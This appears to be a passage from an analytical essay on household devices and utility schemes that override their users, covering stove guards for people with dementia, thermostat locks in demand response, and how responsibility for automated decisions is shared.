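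Runefors and Frantzich estimated the effect of putting a stove guard in every Swedish home. They assumed that guards would work 75 per cent of the time, which they considered generous. Stove fires killed about 4.9 people a year, so the guards would save 3.7 lives and prevent about 16 serious injuries a year. They valued this benefit at 66 kronor a year for a flat and 33 for a house, while a guard cost 258 to 350 kronor a year. They concluded that a general requirement would not pay for itself, though guards for older people might.

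Their costs cover buying, fitting and running the guard, but not the annoyance of losing power while cooking. If the cook would pay 66 kronor to avoid a false cut-off, one a year would cancel the whole benefit for a flat. On their figures, guards would prevent about 467 insured stove fires a year in 4.8 million homes. If each guard also wrongly interrupted one meal a year, there would be roughly 10,000 interrupted meals for every insured fire prevented.

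Figures on actual false cut-offs by stove guards are scarce. DSB (2019) answers a frequently asked question about guards that turn off "randomly" by saying that newer models prevent this, but gives no rate. According to Safera's *What is EN 50615*, the European standard is also meant to keep guards from interfering with cooking.

### Capacity, one decision at a time

A stove guard is more valuable to people who often forget the stove, but a dementia diagnosis does not reliably identify such people. Fire professionals described 35 stove incidents to Hostikka and colleagues. Alcohol or drugs played a part in 43 per cent of them and memory illness in 9 per cent. In 37 per cent, the professionals described no reduced ability.

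A disability that prevents someone from programming a home does not give an agent authority over that person's choices, though some people reason as if it did. *Achieving Human-Agent Teamwork In eHealth Based Pervasive Intelligent Environments* (Ball, Callaghan and Gardner) calls an autonomous system "clearly the superior choice" for users who cannot manage a programmable home themselves. That is convincing for the work of programming, but a woman who cannot program her heating may still know that she wants 23 °C.

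The law in England and Wales makes a similar distinction. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person has or lacks capacity for a particular decision at a particular time. She lacks it if an impairment of her mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a choice. An unwise choice alone does not prove that she lacks capacity, and others must try to help her decide before treating her as unable to.

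By this standard, a woman with dementia might be able to choose her bedroom temperature but not to judge the risk of cooking alone. She may also manage better at breakfast than at supper. A "dementia mode" that restricted every device at once would ignore these differences. An agent can record that she left the hob on three times this month, but this doesn't show that she lacks capacity, since many people with full capacity forget a pan. Cutting the power when she forgets is soft paternalism in Feinberg's sense, because she never chose to let the pan burn. The agent can do this without judging her capacity, but banning her from using the hob would require such a judgement.

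### Consent that comes years earlier

People in the early stages of dementia can often say what they would accept later. A woman might agree to an alarm and an automatic cut-off, but not to letting the system message her daughter or letting someone else control the reset. Specific answers like these are more useful than general consent to "safety features".

A difficulty arises if she later objects. A user who limits her own heating in October can reconsider in January, but someone with advanced dementia may be unable to reconsider the arrangement and still be upset that the stove won't work. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that wishes a person formed while she had capacity should govern her later care, because they express her view of her life as a whole. Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, objected that this can sacrifice the interests of the person as she is now. The two views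 mostly lead to the same conclusion about a burning pan, since she didn't want one before the dementia and doesn't want one now. They can lead to different conclusions if the guard keeps stopping her from making her own coffee, which she still enjoys.

In England and Wales, a binding advance decision can only refuse medical treatment. An occupant's written wishes about a stove would therefore not bind anyone, but people acting for her would have to consider them when judging her best interests.

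### The least restrictive device that works

The Act also tells people acting for her to consider whether something less restrictive would achieve the same purpose. In a kitchen, they could start by clearing the hob and fitting an induction model, and then consider an alarm or a guard. Families do not always go in that order. Hostikka and colleagues report a survey of 101 stove incidents, mostly near misses. Afterwards, 3 per cent of cases led to a safety device being installed, 5 per cent to the stove's fuses being removed and 1 per cent to the stove being removed. These are only a handful of homes, but the alternative to a guard can be losing the use of the stove. Someone in that position has more freedom with a guard that works properly, because it stops only dangerous cooking.

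The least intrusive devices may not be enough for an occupant at risk, who has to set a timer herself or know what an alarm means. Devices also need checking. In one fire in supported housing in Finland, a resident left the hob on, and neither the resident nor the staff knew that its safety timer had failed. Such a failure raises questions of liability as well as safety.

Carers usually have a say in the choice, and their interests differ from those of the person they look after. DSB's *Making life safer for elderly people living at home* urges adult children to "treat" their parents to a stove guard. Even a well-meant present can leave the parent out of the decision. Once the guard is installed, a daughter who receives three alerts a week might want it to cut the power sooner to spare herself the calls, even if the risk of fire has not changed.

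Jones and colleagues want designers always to put users' safety first and also to keep the user in command, but they do not say which principle should take priority when the two conflict. They count carers as secondary users, which makes it even harder to say who is in command. One precaution would be to require anyone who tightens a setting to record the danger it addresses and a review date, and to have someone other than the carer do the review.

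The fire studies measured ignition, injuries and costs, not what people with dementia think of a stove that turns itself off. The nearest evidence concerns older people more generally. Jones and colleagues cite van Hoof and colleagues (2011), whose older respondents did not feel watched by ambient technology and valued the chance to postpone moving into an institution. In another study they cite, service providers and advocates for older people worried about trust, privacy and constant monitoring. Both findings are about monitoring, and people who accept a sensor may still resent losing power halfway through making dinner. A trial at home, with the stove guard removed if she asked, would let a person with dementia find out whether she minds it before her family relied on her consent.

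## Electricity companies that control household thermostats and chargers

In demand response, an electricity company cuts or shifts its customers' electricity use at busy times, often by controlling their devices, and usually pays them for taking part. When the company raises the setpoint of a customer's air conditioning on a hot afternoon, it acts mainly for other people on the same grid, whereas a stove guard protects the people in the building where it cuts the power. Demand response is the largest working example of agents that act against a household's own settings. In *Smart Thermostat DR Gets a Makeover*, Liddell, Austin and Chakraborty count more than 30,000 participants in one scheme run by Sacramento's public utility. Brey warned about outsiders gaining this kind of influence over devices, but households in these schemes have signed up for it.

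### From the grid to the thermostat

American electricity companies have controlled customers' air conditioners since the 1970s, at first with switches that turned the machines off for part of each hour. Smart thermostats let the companies raise the temperature setting by a few degrees instead, and let customers easily change it back.

Under Google's agreement for Nest thermostats, the electricity company notifies Google of an event, and Google's servers change the thermostat's setpoint without anyone in the house having to act. The electricity company does not always control the details. In Sacramento, each thermostat manufacturer uses its own method of saving power while keeping customers comfortable.

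Suppose a user keeps her house at 75 °F (24 °C) and the company calls an event from four until eight. Many schemes cool the house beforehand, so at two o'clock the company might lower the thermostat to 72 °F. At four it raises the setting to 79 °F (26 °C), the air conditioning stops, and a message appears on the thermostat's screen or her phone. When the house reaches 79 °F, the air conditioning starts again to hold it there. At eight the company restores the 75 °F setting.

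If she turns the dial back to 75 °F at six, the thermostat normally obeys and drops out of the event, but the company may be able to prevent this. *Beyond Automation*, by Bourg, Godinez and colleagues, tested two brands of thermostat in 63 Californian homes between 2023 and 2025. One brand's control interface included an option to block the user's override. The researchers never used this option, but it means a company can lock some thermostats without installing anything new.

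The payment usually covers a whole season. Xcel Energy offers customers in Colorado $100 for joining its AC Rewards scheme and $25 for each year they stay. In 2020 it called 15 events of four or six hours each, so the yearly payment came to about $1.67 an event.

Although the customer agreed to the scheme, the raised setpoint is still an agent override.

### Locked at 79 °F

On a Tuesday in August 2022, when it was above 90 °F (32 °C) outside, about 22,000 Xcel customers could not turn up their air conditioning. In Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*, Tony Talarico describes trying to cool his partner's house. The thermostat had locked at 78 or 79 °F and showed a message about an energy emergency. He had overridden earlier events and did not know the company could stop him. Some customers reported on social media that their homes had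 reached 88 °F (31 °C).

Xcel blamed the lock on an unexpected power plant outage combined with the heat and heavy use of air conditioning. One of its vice presidents said that customers had chosen to join and had agreed to give up some control. This was the first lock in the scheme's six years. According to 9NEWS's *Xcel took over thermostats of thousands of customers for the first time*, Xcel's terms let customers leave an event at any time except in rare system emergencies, so the company had reserved the right to lock thermostats. Techdirt's *Colorado Residents Lose Control Of Their ‘Smart’ Thermostats* (2022) nevertheless argues that customers had not understood what they were signing.

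Four years later, a Colorado woman posted a video about a similar message on her thermostat, which was at 79 °F. It told her that she was "not allowed to lower your thermostat set point" because the regional grid was under stress. The Daily Dot could not verify her account, and reports differ on the scheme involved. KLIF's *Could Your Utility Program Temporarily Seize Control Of Your Smart Thermostat?* (2026) names AC Rewards. The Daily Dot mentions only a voluntary scheme with a joining credit of about $50 to $150, which does not match the $100 that AC Rewards pays in Colorado. Other details do fit AC Rewards, since it works through thermostats and 79 °F was one of the temperatures reported in 2022.

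If she had joined AC Rewards, she had reason to be surprised. In August 2026, Xcel Energy's enrolment page told customers that they would stay "in complete control" and could "opt out of any event, any time". The page linked to further questions and answers, but did not itself mention an exception for emergencies. Google's page for Nest owners in the Xcel scheme says that "critical" events can happen at any hour. It also says that users can stop taking part by changing the temperature, but not whether this applies to critical events.

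Users can keep the right to override even in an emergency. EnergyHub runs thermostat schemes for electricity companies. Under its terms for a scheme in Kentucky, it can start an emergency event without notice, but the user can still change the temperature back.

### A warning that contradicted the terms

We Energies, in Wisconsin, promises customers more freedom than Xcel allowed in 2022. TMJ4, a Milwaukee television station, reports that the company may change a thermostat setting by up to 4 °F for no more than four hours at a time. Customers can override the change without incurring a penalty or losing their rewards. More than 8,000 customers had joined the pilot scheme.

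One of them, Rosana Hernandez, had signed up because her electricity bills had reached $250 to $300. Her Nest thermostat was normally at 75 °F but had moved to 77 before the event. When she tried to lower it, the thermostat warned that she could lose rewards. She left it alone, and about 20 minutes later it showed 83 °F (28 °C).

The warning contradicted the company's terms. It may have come from wording that Google uses elsewhere, since Google's agreement for British Columbia states that an override may prevent a user from earning rewards. Hernandez could have overridden the thermostat if she had persisted, but she gave up because of a penalty that, according to We Energies, did not exist. In the company's data, she would look like a customer who was content with the event.

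The 83 °F reading is also hard to explain from the terms, because the 4 °F change they allow would raise 77 °F only to 81 °F. The air conditioning may have been unable to keep up with the heat. A cap on the setpoint limits only the temperature the company can set, so the room can still get hotter.

### How often people override

Thermostat data give a better idea of how many people resist than news reports do, although the estimates vary widely. The largest sample comes from Sarran, Gunay and colleagues (2021), in *A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events*, who examined events that typically ran from around three to six in the afternoon. *Quantifying the Impact of Participant Override Behavior* covers a single scheme in Southern California. *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* uses data that ecobee thermostat owners donated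 for research. Xcel Energy's *Summary of 60-Day Notice* (2022) includes an evaluation of AC Rewards by the consultancy Guidehouse, which asked customers whether they had opted out. *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments* (2025) cites an older industry figure.

| Source | Data | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sarran and colleagues | 6,389 thermostats in North America, summer 2019 | 12.9% |
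| *Quantifying the Impact of Participant Override Behavior* | 403 thermostats, Southern California, 2019 | About 15% of participants across events |
| Xcel Energy | 201 survey responses after events, Colorado, 2020 | 20%, as reported by customers |
| *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments* | Navigant, 2017 | Up to 30% of households |
| *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* | Donated ecobee data | 35% of events |

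Part of the spread is because some figures count overrides per event, while others count customers who override at least once in a summer. Suppose 12.9 per cent of customers override each of 15 events in a summer. The share who override at least once is 12.9 per cent if they are the same customers every time, but about 87 per cent (1 − 0.871¹⁵) if each event draws a fresh random group.

The real pattern is probably closer to the first, because past behaviour predicts overrides. Sarran and colleagues found that the override rate depended especially on how often customers normally changed their thermostats, the outdoor temperature, the length of the event and customers' earlier experience of demand response. *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data*, which covers about 5,000 American households, also links overrides to earlier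 overrides and earlier events, housing type, and indoor and outdoor temperatures.

The studies disagree about some of these causes. In the Southern Californian scheme, people overrode long and short events at similar rates. Bourg and colleagues found that opt-outs stayed steady as the weather got hotter, though with only 63 homes they could easily have missed an effect. They also found slightly more opt-outs on days when the thermostat cooled the house before an event, which companies do partly to keep customers comfortable. Some participants said the warmth felt worse after the cool spell.

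People react faster when the temperature is further from what they want. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* modelled data from 27,764 thermostats and found that people made a 2 °F correction after about 30 minutes on average, and an 8 °F correction after about 15.

Companies can lower the measured override rate without making anyone more comfortable by removing customers who opt out often. Bourg and colleagues report that companies routinely do this. Suppose 10 homes in 100 override every event and the other 90 override one event in 20. The override rate is 14.5 per cent, but it falls to 5 per cent once the company removes the 10 homes.

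The opt-out rate is also lower because many customers don't know that an event is taking place. In the Guidehouse survey, 20 per cent of all respondents said they had opted out, compared with 44 per cent of those who knew about the event. If everyone who opted out knew about the event, only about 45 per cent of respondents knew. Xcel gave advance notice only through the thermostat's app, and few respondents remembered receiving it. Telling customers more would presumably have led to more overrides, so a company that wants a low opt-out rate has a reason to tell them little.

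Too many messages also cause problems. In one test, Bourg and colleagues changed the setpoint every hour to follow the price of electricity, and participants received up to seven notifications during each control period. No thermostat completed all of its commands on any test day.

Customers' reports of discomfort need some caution too. Guidehouse also surveyed 83 people after a day with no event, and nearly half reported a change in comfort.

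### What an override costs the grid

If 8,000 homes each reduce their demand by 1 kW, the grid saves 8 MW. If a fifth of them override the reduction, 1,600 homes return to normal use and the saving falls by 1.6 MW to 6.4 MW. Sarran and colleagues found actual losses of about this proportion. The loss could be larger in practice, because people who opted out in the Californian test tended to set the temperature about a degree beyond where it had been before the event.

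The assumed 1 kW is a little high. Liddell and colleagues compared participants in Sacramento with similar households outside the scheme and measured an average saving of 0.74 kW per home, after any overrides. For 8,000 homes, that would be 5.9 MW.

Savings also shrink as houses warm up and air conditioners restart. In Sacramento's four-hour events in 2024, homes that all started at the same time saved 1.32 kW each in the best hour and 0.34 kW in the worst. For 8,000 homes, that is a fall from 10.6 to 2.7 MW. The worst hour matters most to the company because it determines how much capacity the scheme counts as under California's rules for reliable supply.

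The utility tried to even out the savings by starting different homes at different times. In the worst hour, the average saving rose from 0.34 to 0.48 kW, an increase that would total about 1.1 MW across 8,000 homes. The average over the whole event fell from 0.70 to 0.54 kW, so the total energy saved fell by more than the weakest hour gained. Still, a company concerned about low savings at the end of an event can change the timing before it considers a lock.

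Planners give less weight to a saving that may not arrive when they need it. *Quantifying the Impact of Participant Override Behavior* estimates that overrides cut the Southern Californian scheme's contribution to reliability from 34 to 25 per cent of its nominal capacity, so planners could treat a nominal 10 MW as 2.5 MW of dependable supply instead of 3.4 MW. *Understanding patterns of thermostat overrides after demand response events* (Tomat, Vellei and colleagues, 2022) found that some users' behaviour could cancel the benefit altogether, and recommended tailoring events to different types of user.

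The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of what Xcel gained by locking thermostats in 2022. If each of its 22,190 Colorado customers saved 1 kW, and a fifth of them would otherwise have overridden, the lock preserved about 4.4 MW of savings, equal to the demand of nearly 1,500 central air conditioners drawing 3 kW each. The true figure could be higher, because more people might have tried to override on such a hot day. A large power station can produce hundreds of megawatts, so the gain was comparatively small, but a company facing a shortage may need all of its reserve.

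### Britain, Germany and Ohio

Car charging is easier to interrupt than air conditioning. A car parked at home overnight can charge at three in the morning instead of seven in the evening, and its owner may not notice. Delaying air conditioning for that long would leave the bedroom too hot at bedtime.

Britain gives charger owners an explicit right to override. The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021 require new home and workplace chargers to come with preset charging hours that avoid the weekday peaks, from 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. The owner can change or remove these hours. The user must also be able to override both the preset hours and any demand response, and to cancel the short random delay that stops thousands of chargers from starting at the same moment.

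The one exception is that the charger must block an override that could endanger anyone's health or safety. This clearly covers a dangerous electrical fault. It may also cover a strained grid, since a blackout can put people at risk, but that is less clear. If companies could rely on this broader reading, users might lose much of their right to override.

German law gives users no override, but it limits how far the company can reduce a device's power. Since January 2024, section 14a of the Energy Industry Act has applied to new chargers, heat pumps, air conditioners and home batteries that can draw more than 4.2 kW. When the local network is close to overload, its operator can temporarily reduce their power, though a charger must still get at least 4.2 kW. In return, the household pays lower grid fees, and the operator cannot use a shortage of network capacity as a reason to refuse to connect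 the device. The rule does not affect lights, cookers or ordinary sockets.

In two hours, an 11 kW charger delivers 22 kWh at full power but only 8.4 kWh when limited to 4.2 kW. For a car that uses 18 kWh per 100 km, this reduces the added range from about 122 km to 47 km. Few people would notice the difference overnight, but it would matter to someone who has to leave for a distant hospital at nine in the evening. A household with several controllable devices can have its own energy management system divide the reduced power among them, so it keeps some choice over whether the car or the heat pump gets less.

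Ohio's House Bill 427 would formally authorise voluntary demand response schemes, but it was still a proposal in July 2026, according to O'Neill (2026) in *Utility Companies Want To Take Control Of Your Home's Smart Thermostat*. BGR's *Utility Companies Want To Take Control Of Your Smart Thermostat* reports that some residents accepted the idea if they could join and leave freely. Others thought people who had paid for their home and power should control both. A right to leave the scheme may not help much when a thermostat is locked during an event, so a law on voluntary schemes should also specify whether participants can override an event while it is running.

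### How a device records an opt-out

A right to override works better if the company's system detects that the user has overridden a command. Otherwise, the company might send the same command again an hour later. Matter, an industry standard that lets smart-home devices from different makers work together, supports this in devices such as chargers and water heaters.

A request to adjust a Matter device's energy use includes a reason, either local optimisation, such as using the household's own solar power, or grid optimisation. The device records whether the user has opted out of local adjustments, grid adjustments, both or neither. A user can therefore let her own software delay the water heater until the sun comes out while refusing the electricity company's requests. If she opts out during an adjustment, the device ends it and records her opt-out as the cause.

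The reason attached to a request shows whose interest the request is supposed to serve, but an app could label a company's request as local. The four settings also don't let someone accept control in a grid emergency but refuse it on an ordinary hot day.

Other systems record less. In the Californian test, any change of setpoint during an event counted as a partial opt-out, whether a person or a smart-home system made it. A household agent that lowered the temperature to suit its owner's habits could therefore opt her out without her knowledge, and the company would count this as her decision.

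Companies can also use these records against customers. EnergyHub (2026) includes a customer's opt-out status in the data for a Texas scheme, along with their identity and electricity bill. Center for Energy and Environment, a Minnesota organisation, describes a business version of AC Rewards in which customers may opt out of as many voluntary events as they need, but Xcel may remove those who opt out too often. Removing them is fair if the payment is for reducing demand, but customers who want to keep the payment may hesitate to use the override, even though the terms allow unlimited opt-outs.

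### Agreeing once, for a credit

Supply and demand on a grid have to match at every moment. O'Connor (2026) explains in *Electricity Demand Response*, a briefing for Colorado's legislators, that excess demand can damage equipment and cause long blackouts. In an emergency, companies may cut off one area after another to prevent a wider failure. Locking a thermostat at 79 °F is much milder, because the air conditioning still works and the fridge and any medical equipment keep running. Demand response also reduces the need for power plants that stand idle for most of the year. O'Connor notes that Xcel recently projected a capacity shortage and plans to use demand response to help cover it.

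A customer who takes the credit and then overrides every event leaves others to make up the difference. Commenters quoted by The Daily Dot made a similar argument about the woman in Colorado, who had accepted the money and now wanted back the control she had sold. This argument is stronger than it would be if she had set the limit only to restrain herself, because the company and its other customers are relying on her.

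How much control a customer has sold depends on what she knew when she agreed. If she read that she would stay in complete control, she has good reason to think she can override the company's settings, even if a rare exception appears in other terms. Talarico's reaction suggests that knowing about the exception would have mattered to him. A company that wants the power to lock thermostats should disclose it next to the credit, along with the highest temperature it can set and the longest time a lock can last.

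Only the electricity account holder can join the Nest scheme, but the temperature affects everyone in the home. A lodger or a grandmother who moved in after enrolment has not agreed to the scheme. The woman in the 2026 video asked for an easier way to opt out for households with babies or elderly people, who cope less well with heat.

People who struggle with their electricity bills may also accept terms that a richer household would refuse. Hernandez joined to reduce a bill she found expensive, and Denver7's *Coloradans on fixed incomes struggle to afford cooling costs* reports that Xcel was seeking to raise the average bill by about 10 per cent in 2026. Such customers' agreement still counts, but their acceptance of a small credit is weak evidence that they consider a locked thermostat a fair exchange.

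Companies can also get a reduction by asking for one. In August 2025, Xcel Energy (2025) encouraged customers to set their thermostats to 78 °F or higher from three until ten. Another option is to charge customers for overriding. Some Sacramento customers pay an extra 50 cents per kilowatt-hour during events in return for cheaper power at other times in summer, so running a 3 kW air conditioner through a four-hour event would cost an extra $6. These customers reduced their demand by 0.98 kW on average, compared with 0.74 kW for the others, though the utility had mostly recruited people whose usual habits would make them better off on the tariff. Customers who are charged for overriding still make the final decision, but some people would endure a dangerously hot room to save $6.

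One agreement is therefore enough to let the company change the setpoint first and withhold a credit from customers who keep changing it back. A lock also requires clear disclosure. Even a customer who knowingly accepts a lock should be able to end it for health reasons without the company's permission. As with the alcohol lock, someone could check her reasons afterwards.

A lock should also end automatically when the room gets too hot. A Maryland scheme described by BGR lets customers set a temperature limit. In September 2021, Guidehouse suggested that Xcel consider a temperature threshold. Xcel promised further analysis of thresholds the following April and locked the thermostats four months later.

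## Who is responsible when the agent changes the outcome

If someone had fallen ill in a Colorado home during the 2022 thermostat lock, the customer, Xcel and the thermostat's maker could each have blamed one of the others. The customer had joined the scheme, Xcel had called the event that locked the thermostat, and the maker had built a thermostat that a company could lock remotely. Responsibility is much clearer with an ordinary switch, because a person who turns off a heater by hand knows that she made the room colder, and other people can ask her why.

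When an agent mediates the user's command, the temperature also depends on the software, the company that made it, the data it has learned from and the settings somebody chose. The command is still one cause of the result, but the user can't be sure what that result will be. People expect an explanation when something goes wrong, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that assigning responsibility gets harder as systems become more complex.

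### One frosty weekend, four outcomes

Suppose a user turns off her heating before going away for a weekend in January. The forecast is for hard frost, which could burst her pipes. Her agent has a frost rule that can turn the heating back on at 7 °C, and the agent's maker advertises this as a benefit. An installer fitted the system and chose its settings.

The agent may obey the user or override her, and either choice may or may not lead to harm. In the last version below, she turned off the heating because the boiler smelled of burning, and the agent had no sensor to detect the smell.

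| What happens | The user answers for | The maker answers for | The installer answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent obeys and the pipes burst | Turning off the heating despite the forecast | The frost rule's failure to act or warn her | Any wrong setting or badly placed sensor |
| The agent obeys and the pipes survive | Taking the risk | The same failure, though it cost nobody anything | The same mistakes, if any |
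| The agent overrides her and the pipes survive | Accepting the frost rule, if she knew about it | Overruling her, and whether it told her | Whether they explained the rule |
| The agent overrides her and the boiler catches fire | Whether she reported the smell or used the boiler's own switch | Restarting a boiler its owner had shut down | Whether they showed her how to shut it down completely |

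A maker that gives its agent the power to override users can be blamed when the agent doesn't use it. If the agent lets a user turn the heating off, people will ask its maker why it obeyed, though they wouldn't ask the maker of an ordinary switch. The agent could have kept the heating on, and the user may have relied on it to do so.

The first two versions differ only in luck. The user took the same risk and the frost rule failed in the same way, but in the second version the night was milder than forecast. She therefore has no loss to claim for, and the maker may not learn about the fault until a colder weekend.

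In the third version, the agent was right about the frost, but the user can still object that it should have asked her. If she had forgotten the forecast, a message to her phone might have been enough. In the fourth version, unlike the guide-dog case, the user has information that the agent lacks. Her command was the only sign of it, and the agent ignored it. A maker could foresee that people sometimes turn off a boiler because something is wrong with it, and provide an "off" setting that the frost rule can't reverse.

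### Responsibility that comes with the button

Bohn, Coroamă and colleagues note in *Disappearing Computers Everywhere* that a manual override for emergencies would give the user both full power to make the decision and responsibility for it.

Holding the user responsible is fair if she has a real choice. Suppose the agent tells her that the pipes may freeze and asks whether she still wants the heating off. If she says yes, most of the responsibility for a burst pipe is hers. But if the agent sends the question to a phone she has left at home, she is held responsible for a choice she didn't really have. The same is true if the message mentions the saving on gas but not the frost.

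Bohn and colleagues also want people to be given an account of what automatic processes have done, but they see a practical obstacle. In one of their examples, people pay by the minute for every seat they use, and the tiny payments become too numerous for anyone to check. Similarly, a household agent that logged 200 decisions a day would produce 73,000 entries a year. Its maker could hardly argue that a user had approved every decision just because she was free to read the log.

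### When nobody had enough control

Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. He starts from the principle that responsibility requires control, which means that a person must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between different actions.

The maker of an ordinary product passes control to the user through the operating instructions, which can be as informal as common knowledge about candles. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down her house, she is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible because she could not expect it to explode.

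If a machine keeps learning after it is sold, its maker can't list in advance everything it might do. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting. The maker couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own program after it was installed. In another example, a robot pet learns that galloping saves battery power and then runs into a child.

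Software that learns by trial and error cannot avoid some errors, because it has to try things that turn out badly. Mozer's house in Colorado, for example, set the lights too low to test whether anyone would object. An engineer can read and correct an explicit rule like those in the Essex room, but Matthias points out that nobody can read what a neural network has learned, so engineers have to test it and infer its contents from its behaviour.

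In the frosty weekend example, suppose the agent has noticed that the user turns off the heating every Friday and that the pipes have always survived. It gradually gives the frost rule less weight, and on the coldest night in ten years it does nothing. No programmer wrote that decision, and the user didn't know about it. Matthias thinks society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or find a way to deal with the responsibility gap.

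Matthias concludes too quickly that a maker who cannot predict one of the agent's decisions is not responsible for the outcome. The maker decides what the agent may learn about. An agent can experiment harmlessly with the brightness of a lamp, but a maker that lets it experiment with frost protection risks freezing the user's pipes. The maker could have kept the minimum temperature out of the learning process, as the Essex group did with its safety rules. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a lift maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. He treats this as a separate point, but it covers much of what a user injured by a household product would want to raise.

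It is also easier to arrange payment for damage than to assign blame. Matthias mentions that societies already use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. An insurer can pay for the pipes even if no person deserves blame.

He argues that a person cannot supervise a machine that knows more than she does. This applies especially to overrides, because the agent's extra knowledge is often the best reason for letting it override its user, as with the car engine running in the garage. A maker therefore can't easily claim both that its agent overrode the user because it knew better and that she should have caught its mistake.

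### The person nearest the accident

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person with little control over an automated system can end up with most of the blame. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Her first case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off backup pumps that had started automatically. More than a third of the core melted. Early news reports, based on statements from the plant's management and officials, blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator, so the operators had to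 infer it from another tank, which stayed full. The managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but objects that the people who designed the control room and cut corners on maintenance received too little of the blame.

A household user could be blamed for damage that a faulty app helped cause. Suppose the agent restores the heating on Friday evening, the user cancels this from her phone because the app wrongly shows a mild forecast, and the pipes burst. If the maker's log contains only "cancelled by user, 21:10", she appears to be the sole cause. The maker can then cite her override in its defence, even though the override button was meant to protect her authority.

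Blame doesn't always fall on the nearest person. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer. By the time the accidents became public, months of investigation had found the software at fault. Elish chose famous accidents and studied mainly how Americans perceived them, so her cases can't show how often people wrongly blame the nearest person. She also leaves legal liability aside.

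A burst pipe will rarely make the news, so press coverage matters less at home. She also observes that people who believe an accident was their own fault may not use their legal rights, and this applies better to the home. For example, a user who remembers turning off the heating might pay the plumber herself and never ask why the frost rule failed.

### Responsibility shared with a thermostat

The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek (2009) doubts that the person and the device can be separated so neatly. His *Ambient Intelligence and Persuasive Technology* discusses the EconoMeter, a display that shows drivers how their driving affects fuel consumption. If a driver slows down because of it, Verbeek attributes the action to a "hybrid" that is partly human and partly technological. He argues that moral decisions can be a joint product of people and devices because devices direct what people do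 and how they see their options, though he doesn't think devices are conscious or have purposes of their own.

This account draws attention to how the agent may have influenced the user's decision, which the other accounts can miss. She may have turned off the heating because the agent had just displayed "Save £9 this weekend". She made the decision, but she might have decided differently if the message had shown the frost warning beside the saving.

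In *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, Peterson and Spahn (2010) reject earlier versions of Verbeek's view. They argue that technologies affect people but are passive, and that the active party is the designer or inventor who decides to make or sell them. A path through an Alpine valley directs people's steps, but nobody would say it has intentions. They accept that a technology can change how we should judge an action, but not that the technology itself is responsible.

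When people share responsibility with a device, the device's share may in practice fall to nobody. According to *From Assigning to Designing Technological Agency*, a pressing question for Verbeek's theory is how to assign responsibility to people when technology mediates the results of their actions. If the user is responsible for half the damage from a burst pipe and the thermostat for the other half, nobody pays the thermostat's half, because a thermostat has no money. It also can't apologise or explain itself in court.

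The two views are closer than they appear, because Verbeek agrees that a technology's design reflects human intentions. His account can help show how the £9 message influenced the user, but someone still has to find out who wrote the message, who approved it and who left the frost out of it. Peterson and Spahn are right to insist on this step, although their examples are mostly bombs, bridges and word processors, which don't change their behaviour after they are designed. If an agent learns, someone also has to find out who decided what it could learn.

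### Whether people stop checking

People may become less careful when they expect a machine to catch their mistakes, which researchers call automation complacency. Elish cites aviation research showing that pilots' awareness generally falls as automation increases, and that their skills decline when automation takes over. She connects this with the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board. Two of the three pilots had significant flying experience only in highly automated Airbuses, and some analysts attribute the pilots' failure to recover from a stall largely to lost skill.

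Few people ever watched a boiler as closely as pilots watch their instruments, so householders have less vigilance to lose. But habits such as checking the forecast or glancing at the hob before leaving could weaken. Householders also have no co-pilot, so someone else is less likely to notice a lapse in time. The aviation findings make complacency at home plausible, but they don't measure it.

An agent can still be useful if its user becomes slightly less careful, but a large loss of care can cancel the benefit. Suppose a user without an agent forgets about the frost on 5 per cent of cold weekends. An agent that catches nine mistakes out of ten would reduce the unprotected weekends to 0.5 per cent. If she relies on it so much that she now forgets half the time, the figure returns to 5 per cent, and it rises to 50 per cent if the agent loses its internet connection.

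Complacency is probably most dangerous with protection that people seldom see working. A user notices at once when a lamp fails to come on, but a frost rule may not be needed for two winters, so she can go on trusting it long after it has stopped working. The agent could test the rule each autumn and tell her the result, which would also remind her that the pipes can freeze.

### What the new European rules cover

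The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets common rules for compensating people harmed by defective products, and expressly includes software as a product. The rules will apply to products first placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive will continue to cover older ones. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* gives the starting point as "after 9 December". A correction published in May 2026 changed this to "after 8 December", because otherwise neither directive would have covered products launched on the 9th.

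An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's ability to keep learning, its likely interaction with other devices and the needs of its intended users. They must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so, which could apply to the frost rule or to a stove guard that leaves the power on.

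Makers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. They can't use that defence if the defect comes from software, from an update or from the lack of an update needed for safety, as long as these remain within the maker's control. A maker that can supply updates has that control. The frost agent's maker therefore couldn't avoid liability just because the thermostat worked properly when it was sold.

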